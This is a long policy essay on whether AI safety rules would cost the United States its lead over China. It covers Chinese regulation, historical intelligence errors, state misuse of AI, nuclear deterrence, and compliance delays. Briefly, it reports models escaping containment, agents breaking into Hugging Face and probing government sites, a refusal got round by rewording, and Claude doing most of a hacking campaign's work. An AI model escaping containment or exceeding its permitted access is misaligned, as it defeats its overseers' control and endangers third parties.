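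The 2023 rules also exempt AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the Chinese public. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally to design the next one without being covered by the rules. This situation worries Amodei most. The regulator's framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance, not law. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants placed inside AI companies. It relies on developers' duties, technical standards, security assessments and outside testing.

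China's record refutes the claim that any regulation would make a country lose the race, since Chinese companies kept up while complying with a good deal of it. The record is much weaker evidence about how much strict safety rules would slow the development of frontier models, because China has mostly regulated the content that models produce for the public.

### Two readings of the same record

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, makes the best-known case against the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and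 that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They found no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. They saw the race to AGI as one between American companies.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion, limited to what China does "in public". They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers' habit of publishing their models supports this conclusion. Giving away Kimi K3, for example, is hard to reconcile with seeking a decisive advantage over Americans.

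However, the limits of public evidence are a serious problem. A government that had decided to build superintelligence first would have good reason to hide that goal by emphasizing uses such as manufacturing and weather forecasting. Early in 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Fear of poaching and leaks would explain both measures, but they would also be useful at the start of a secret project.

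China's leaders can also change course quickly. In December 2022, they dropped most of their strict Covid controls within weeks, after defending them for almost three years. Evidence from 2025 that Beijing was uninterested in AGI may therefore be out of date. Thompson writes that experts insisted "for a long time" that Beijing was uninterested. The companies' talk of self-improvement and the *Qiushi* article both suggest that opinion is changing.

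Even if Beijing decided to race, it would not have any more chips. It could order companies to pool the chips they have, but that would leave them with fewer for their customers, and outsiders would probably notice the shortage. The evidence available in December 2026 favours Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall on what the state is doing now. It gives much less assurance about what the state will do once Chinese models can do most AI research.

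### How talk of a race can start one

Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because of the actions it inspires. They think race talk alone can set off a security dilemma. If American officials announce a plan to dominate, Chinese officials who want a bigger AI programme may win arguments against those who want caution.

There is some evidence that American statements about AI weaken the case for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. After Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, an editorial in the state-run *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" to preserve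 American dominance. In February, the same newspaper had published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first, a case that becomes harder to make when caution looks like an American tactic.

American talk of an AI race can't fully explain China's ambitions, because China adopted its 2017 AI plan before that talk had spread through Washington. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had impressed Chinese officials by beating the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the plan then set off much of the American alarm. Each country has been reacting to the other for a decade. The theory that American talk pushes China to race is most useful as a warning about a state race to superintelligence, which China does not yet seem to have begun.

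### Four earlier judgements about a rival

Governments have often had to guess whether a rival was building a dangerous weapon, and some of their best-known mistakes bear on this one.

**The German atomic bomb.** German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists, uranium and a motive. But in 1942 the German army gave up control of the project after deciding that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. The United States began the Manhattan Project the same year and spent about $2 billion on it. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The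 Allies had inferred a crash programme from Germany's ability to start one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

**The missile gap.** American analysts made a related mistake in the late 1950s, when some expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles and it had four. Khrushchev wanted such missiles and his country could make them, but Soviet planners found the first model too cumbersome to build in large numbers and waited for better ones. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so Soviet boasts influenced estimates until satellite pictures began arriving in August 1960. The United States still deployed about 1,000 missiles of a new type. The competition helped drive a Soviet buildup, and by about 1970 the Soviet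 Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), unaware of the test, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely. American officials knew that Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb, but they underestimated how much his spies and a huge effort at home could speed up the work. Stalin had played down the weapon in public. In September 1946, a year after putting his security chief in charge of building a bomb, he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. A leader's public lack of interest in a technology is therefore poor evidence of a country's plans, and reassuring estimates of how long it will need to catch up are unreliable too.

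In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. About a year later it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed them. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the leak, but Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had given up its biological weapons.

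Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is the most troubling precedent for AI because it used ordinary drug research as cover, and a military AI project could be hidden in a commercial data centre in the same way. But the AI project would be harder to hide, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips and a lot of electricity, while anthrax can be grown in a few rooms.

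These are famous mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how often such judgements go wrong or in which direction, but they do suggest which evidence to trust. Analysts misjudged Germany by relying on its capability, and misjudged the Soviet Union in both directions by relying on official statements. Changes in people's behaviour were more reliable evidence. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all stopped publishing their models in the same month, and their best researchers disappeared from public view, that would be better evidence of a state race than any statement in a five-year plan.

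## What foreign states do with AI and what a lead would add

Foreign governments can do harm with AI long before anyone builds a superintelligence. American AI companies have caught several of them doing so, usually with American models. Advocates of the race argument cite hostile states as the reason to stay ahead, so it matters whether a longer American lead would have prevented each case.

The published record is skewed toward misuse that companies can see on their own services. Anthropic finds misuse of Claude and Google finds misuse of Gemini, but neither can see a government running a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers. The cases therefore prove that states do these things, but not how often they do them or whose models they use most.

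### Hacking with American models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The group's human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one part of the operation, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

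Claude's results included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks, though models have become much more capable since then.

The United States already led in frontier models, and the attackers used an American one, so the case gives little support to the claim that being ahead keeps a country safe. Anthropic banned accounts over ten days and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations. The case is a good argument for legal duties on developers to check who their customers are, watch for misuse and report attacks.

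Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a similar case involving a Russian-speaking operator whose activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian state hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Russia is much further behind the United States in AI than China is, so if a long lead were enough to prevent this kind of spying, it should have prevented this operation.

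Another group, apparently based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. Anthropic concluded that a sophisticated attack is no longer a sign that a government is behind it, because criminals and lone activists now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

Google has found much the same pattern. In November, Google (2025) reported that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use its models for everything from studying their targets to stealing data. It also reported that one suspected Chinese group had used Gemini at several stages of a single campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* summarises a further report from February 2026, which found that government-backed groups mainly used AI to research targets and deceive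 people. Google had not yet seen any of them achieve a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

### Surveillance and propaganda

Governments also use AI against their own citizens and exiles. Anthropic linked three sets of Claude accounts to local police and state security in China. A municipal cyber police unit produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Another user, with ties to a police academy, named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". A state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Claude refused some of this work, but one user got what they wanted by rewording the request.

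Two units associated with Iranian security agencies used Claude to build surveillance software, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. In Mali, someone who was probably a consultant to the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on a local model, so Anthropic could stop helping with the programming but couldn't switch the system off.

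A longer American lead would have made little difference to any of this. The users wanted translation, summaries, routine reports and ordinary software, and models well behind the frontier can supply all of those.

Propaganda depends even less on having the best model, because its main difficulty is usually finding an audience. Anthropic described nine influence operations, some of them commercial, and most of the content it found drew little or no genuine interest. The exceptions mostly came from states that already had their own way to reach people. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, for example, broadcast its material daily on a local radio station. Three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to plan campaigns and make official messages look independent, and some of the results appeared on sympathetic channels.

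Publishing more articles doesn't guarantee more readers. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under invented journalists' names. Most of the content drew little visible interest. The network's 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported that country's government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

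### What the Chinese military buys and builds

In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought its armed forces probably planned to use language models to produce fake news and imitate people online.

Purchasing records provide more concrete evidence. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment. It estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and maintenance. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the same centre, studied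 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found universities and newer technology firms among the top suppliers, as well as state-owned arms companies. The contracts are good evidence of a broad effort to put AI into existing military work, but they don't show how well the equipment performs, and China doesn't publish its most secret purchases.

Some of that effort has relied on Claude. Of six weapons-related cases that Anthropic disclosed, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen:

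- A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese arms manufacturer drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, apparently to sell it to the navy.
- A researcher with links to China's Academy of Military Sciences built software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.
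- A Chinese intelligence writer compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers.
- A Russian team, probably freelancers, worked on software for a swarm of attack drones and tested it in simulation.
- A Moscow procurement manager looked for ways around European trade controls.
- A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

None of these users is known to have put a new weapon into service with Claude's help. The researcher with the Taiwan scenario also ran a separate model on an internal network, so losing access to Claude might have been only an inconvenience.

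In another case, a user with probable ties to the Chinese military asked Moonshot's Kimi to examine camera footage of a person under surveillance. Moonshot passed the request to Claude, an American model, which did the work. The user didn't know this, and at first neither did Anthropic.

### The case for leading anyway

The strongest evidence that a lead helps is that Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of illicit distillation. These models have stronger safeguards. The country with the best models can decide who uses them, so if those models were Chinese, no American company could ban anyone from using them.

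But a lead only has this effect if developers use it to restrict access. Staff at the Chinese company Z.ai gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. When one developer voluntarily tightens its controls, determined users can go to a competitor, which is a reason for a common legal minimum. Such a minimum would not cover open-weight models, so it would only delay misuse, and it might push some states towards models that nobody can monitor.

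Better models also help defenders. In its account of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to hackers also make it crucial for stopping them, and its investigators used Claude to analyse the evidence. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal. If China's best open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as the British AI Security Institute estimated, American defenders could spend that time finding and fixing flaws before every attacker has a model that can find them.

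This is a good argument for staying ahead in cybersecurity. It also supports some restraint, because defenders lose their head start if a developer sells a new model to everyone as soon as it is ready. Anthropic, for example, used its lead to give defenders a head start when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first.

### How a lead could become decisive

Espionage and propaganda are familiar problems between states. The most urgent form of the race argument concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a study by the think tank IAPS, for example, describes China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party fell from power or the country ceased to be a great power.

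The usual route starts with recursive self-improvement. Suppose a leader is six months ahead. Its AI takes 12 months to double in ability, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better AI does better research. The follower goes through the same stages six months later:

| Months since the leader began | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
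|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 4.8 times |

The lead never exceeds six months, but the advantage it gives keeps growing. If each doubling instead took twice as long as the one before, the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 1.4 after its first doubling and only about 1.1 after its third. The argument over self-improvement is largely about which pattern is closer to the truth.

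Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, which are normal in technology. So far, AI developers have had to multiply their training compute for each further improvement. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are opinions, and nobody has yet observed a full cycle of the kind in the table.

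In the fast version, the leader's ability would become infinite by month 24, so a shortage of chips, electricity or ideas must stop the process earlier. A follower with similar resources would reach the same limit about six months later. Until then the leader would have an enormous advantage, but it could make that advantage permanent only by using it. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to do that: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into lasting submission. Politicians who talk about winning the race rarely say which they mean.

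### From a better model to a stronger country

A leader would have to turn its models into power before the follower caught up. People who believe this is possible imagine a weapon that overwhelms every defence, along with much faster science and industrial growth, as in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The best-known sceptic, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon, addresses each of these routes in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND.

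Cyber operations are the fastest way to use a lead in AI, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Fearon thinks a country could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if its AI found every intruder in the country's systems while disabling an enemy's communications. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides had similar tools, neither could be sure that its equipment would work in a war, so starting one would be riskier.

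New weapons take longer because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, trained operators and many decisions by people who disagree. Early adopters can still gain an advantage. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Fearon guesses that once several countries have advanced AI, it will favour defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

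Economic growth is the slowest route and depends most on things that AI companies don't control, since faster research doesn't by itself build power stations or open mines. China's large supply of electricity and its manufacturing industry might even let it gain more than the United States from an equally good model. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter in the Perry World House collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, learn from them by espionage, and then put the technology to better use.

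Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. The comparison suggests that a country seeking a lasting lead should focus on chips and energy, and that exempting model developers from safety rules would do little to improve either.

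### Would nuclear deterrents survive?

Even a country with far better weapons and a far larger economy would have trouble dominating a rival that could destroy its cities in retaliation. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) treats this threat of a second strike as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. North Korea, for example, has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

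Fearon argues that AI would cancel this protection only if it let a country destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or gave it an almost perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike requires finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and hitting them at nearly the same time. If, as a hypothetical example, an attacker had to destroy 300 weapons and had a 99% chance with each, independently of the others, its chance of destroying them all would be about 5%. If its chance with each weapon were 99.9%, the overall chance would rise to about 74%, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. The attacker couldn't rehearse the operation, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of these odds. The defender could make the problem harder with decoys, or by moving missile submarines into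 large lakes that enemy vessels can't reach.

The chances would not be independent if a cyberattack disabled the command system for all the weapons at once, which makes cyber operations the more serious threat to deterrence. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, and that governments can separate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. A nuclear power that feared missile defence could build weapons that arrive by other means. Russia has responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

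He concludes that AI would change who wins small contests but wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a clash between great powers. A clash between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can prevail over the stronger one. If he is right, China reaching AGI first would be a setback for the United States but would not justify "costly or extreme policy measures" to prevent it.

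Fearon makes one large exception, for an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders, to which he has no answer. But he adds that if AI could have unlimited powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Rendall and colleagues are not reassured, because a threat that is hard to imagine isn't necessarily improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. More practically, they argue that deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike is dangerous. Fearon accepts much of this. He expects frightened states to build more weapons and adopt riskier procedures, and he considers mutual fear in a crisis a more likely danger than a planned attack.

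Racing brings the frightening period closer and gives both sides less time to prepare, although someone who favours it could take the same uncertainty as a reason not to let China get there first. Spending on submarines, decoys and secure communications is a cheaper precaution, and it protects a country whoever leads in AI. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI programme is less promising. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, or know enough about the other's progress to justify a war.

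Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that resembles today's, and for a good deal beyond it, but it is weaker for superintelligence. He deliberately uses the term AGI for everything from existing models to systems that vastly exceed human ability, which is too broad a range for him to say flatly that AGI won't undo the nuclear revolution.

### Documented, plausible and speculative threats

Foreign states have been documented using AI for espionage, surveillance of dissidents, covert propaganda and military software. They do this now with models behind the frontier, so improving frontier models does little to stop them. Safeguards, customer checks and well-defended networks do more.

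Faster Chinese targeting in a war over Taiwan is plausible, and it is probably the strongest argument for a military lead. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon thinks the time each side takes to adapt could matter there. A lead of a few months might then affect the outcome, but only if it were a lead in working equipment.

Biological weapons are another plausible threat, and Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make them than about states. Anthropic described five cases in which scientists, several with links to states, used Claude for research that could be used for either medicine or weapons. It did not accuse the scientists of intending harm or see the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. A national lead offers limited protection, because a pathogen would be just as dangerous if a weaker model had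 helped to make it. The United States and China both have reasons to prevent AI from being used to make one.

A decisive strategic advantage is speculative. It would require self-improvement to accelerate, the leader to stay ahead throughout, the leader to turn its models into usable power within months, and that power to overcome a nuclear deterrent. If each step had an even chance given the earlier ones, the probability of all four would be about 6%. Someone who thinks AI will soon do nearly all research might put it much higher, and Fearon would put it much lower. At 6%, the danger would still count against a safety rule, but the loss would have to be multiplied by 0.06 before being compared with the risk of a catastrophe.

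## What safety rules cost in time and money

Safety rules can endanger the American lead only by slowing American developers down, and they differ enormously in how much they could do that. Most of the laws and bills under discussion in 2026 fit on a scale with four steps, from lightest to heaviest:

| Kind of rule | Main examples | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, EU duties for general-purpose models | SB 53 and the EU duties apply now, the RAISE Act from January 2027 |
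| Outside testing and audits | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill | Proposals in Congress |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress |
| Limits on the pace of development | SAFE AI Act, which also covers testing and release | Discussion draft |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours to report incidents. The EU also makes developers of the most capable models test them for severe risks and guard them against theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging around published safety plans.

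The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June. The draft would have required two outside audits a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

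The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let regulators set limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to stop a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government would have to convince a federal judge that the model was an imminent threat, likely to cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

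None of these federal proposals is law. The new Democratic majorities will probably push for one in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

Companies are agreeing to some of the same measures without a law. On 3 December the White House announced that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. Still, the administration makes the race argument itself, and it is unlikely to have arranged the audits if it thought they could lose the race.

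### From a compliance bill to days of delay

Official cost estimates are of little use for frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI law put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, or about 4% of that price. The estimate covered AI used for purposes such as screening job applicants, and the duties for general-purpose models came later.

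The blogger Scott Alexander made a more relevant estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumed a big company would spend $25 million on similar work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add 0.1% at most. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

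Alexander also supplies a way to turn money into time. He reckons that having ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. If a rule raises the cost of training by a fraction c, the developer needs that much more money to buy the same compute, and the delay is roughly

delay = log₁₀(1 + c) × (1 to 2 years)

Two percent of a $25 billion budget is $500 million. Since log₁₀(1.02) is 0.0086, the delay is three to six days, or at most about 5% of a four-month lead. Four months is the low end of the range that most tests supported in mid-2026.

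The weakest part of the estimate is the training budget, which Alexander forecast before GPT-6 existed. If a training run cost only $2.5 billion and compliance still cost $500 million, compliance would rise to 20% of the training cost and the delay to between one and two months. But $500 million would pay for METR a hundred times over, which suggests that the compliance figure is too high. Converting the cost into time may also exaggerate the delay, since Moonshot has come close to American models with far less compute.

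Controlling a dangerous model costs more than reporting on it. In August, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring of models that use tools, and estimated that this added 20% to the inference compute (the computing a model does to produce its output) being monitored. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also reports that tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays". If half of a company's compute went on monitored work, its total compute bill would rise by 10%, which the formula converts to a delay of 15 to 30 days. SB 53 lets companies decide whether to pay for such monitoring. A stricter law might require it, so estimates based only on paperwork and tests would understate that law's cost.

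### Delays that have already happened

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company acted after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

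The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. It began after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites in unexpected ways.

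The government caused a delay of its own in June, when its temporary ban took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 19 days. These delays can be compared with the lead directly:

| Delay | Days | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costing 2% of a training budget | 3 to 6 | 3 to 5% | 1 to 3% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 9% | 5% |
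| OpenAI's August pause | 14 | 12% | 6% |
| Shutdown of Anthropic's two models | 19 | 16% | 8% |
| Longest review under Trump's June order | 30 | 25% | 12% |
| Longest review in an earlier draft of the order | 90 | 74% | 37% |

The table exaggerates how much OpenAI's pauses set back the United States, because Anthropic and Google could keep working. A law that stopped every American developer for 11 days would use up more of the national lead. But no regulator ordered OpenAI to pause. It lost 25 days because its models had got out of control or might have. A containment rule that delayed OpenAI by six days and had a one-in-four chance of preventing both pauses would, on average, have saved more time than it took.

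NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that some critics said the June shutdown gave valuable time to Chinese developers of open models. The shutdown cost Anthropic sales because it took two finished models off the market. The company was still free to train its next model, although its foreign employees also lost access to the two finished ones.

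### When waiting times add up

Delays from a 30-day review before every release would not accumulate if the company could use each new model internally while it waited. Every model would reach customers 30 days late, but the company would start training each one on schedule.

If the company can't use a model until the review ends, and needs that model to build the next one, the waits add up. Four models a year with a 30-day wait for each would total 120 days, almost exactly a four-month lead. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but under the SAFE AI Act evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. The SAFE AI Act could therefore slow development much more, and so could the wait that Amodei wants before a new model helps build its successor. The argument for testing this early is that a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees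 it, as OpenAI's did.

How long a review takes also depends on who carries it out. OpenAI has proposed mandatory testing by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that this would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, an agency would have to approve models without adequate testing or delay them. The June House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is 20 times Alexander's guess at METR's budget, and only about five companies make frontier models that would need testing.

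### Can good rules speed developers up?

Abiri argues that rules are cheap and that well-designed ones often help innovation, because companies can plan around them and investors prefer predictable markets. His evidence comes mostly from other industries, and some of it doesn't apply well to an AI race measured in months.

He relies most on environmental regulation, citing a meta-analysis of 58 studies that he says confirms that such rules consistently drive innovation. Another review he cites concluded more mildly that the rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technologies. That refutes the claim that regulation always ruins an industry, but it doesn't show that a regulated industry moves faster overall.

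California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which Abiri says produced Tesla, worked partly by creating a market, because other carmakers had to build electric cars or buy credits from a company that did. AI safety rules could likewise create markets for monitoring tools and secure data centres. But an American AI company might have only months to recover its costs, while carmakers had years. The rules also wouldn't bind a Chinese competitor training models in China, whereas foreign carmakers had to comply with California's requirement to sell there.

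Drug approval is a better comparison for the MONITOR Act. Abiri reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress set deadlines for the agency and let it charge companies fees. Funding and deadlines can therefore make approvals much faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than most estimates of the entire American lead in AI.

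Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed its security assessment. Once they had standardised the paperwork, Abiri writes, most leading Chinese models passed the assessment within weeks.

Abiri's financial evidence is weaker. British start-ups that joined a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, got authorised 40% faster than others. Both groups were regulated, so the figure doesn't show how firms would fare without regulation, and the regulator chose which firms could join. IBM cut the time it took to clear data for use by more than half after adopting standards for recording where the data came from, but the company measured the result itself. A survey that he offers as early evidence on AI rules is actually about investors in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

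His narrower conclusion, that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does, holds up well. He himself gives the best counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act. This law, America's main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

### Small firms, open models and fifty states

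The banking example supports a strong objection to AI rules, which is that compliance has fixed costs. Testing that costs $25 million adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $250 million one. A law that applied to every developer could therefore protect the largest companies from newcomers.

Legislators can mostly avoid this by exempting small companies. Anthropic's framework, for example, applies to a maker of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up with a $250 million training budget would normally fall below both thresholds.

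Exemptions for small firms help open-weight developers less, because some of the rules require things they can't do at any price. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require companies developing advanced systems to be able to suspend or shut them down, but a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and a company that can't monitor or correct its model once it's released may decide not to publish it.

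If American companies stopped publishing models, more of the world would build on Chinese ones. But a review that applied to every model sold in the United States might shut Chinese open models out of the American market, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

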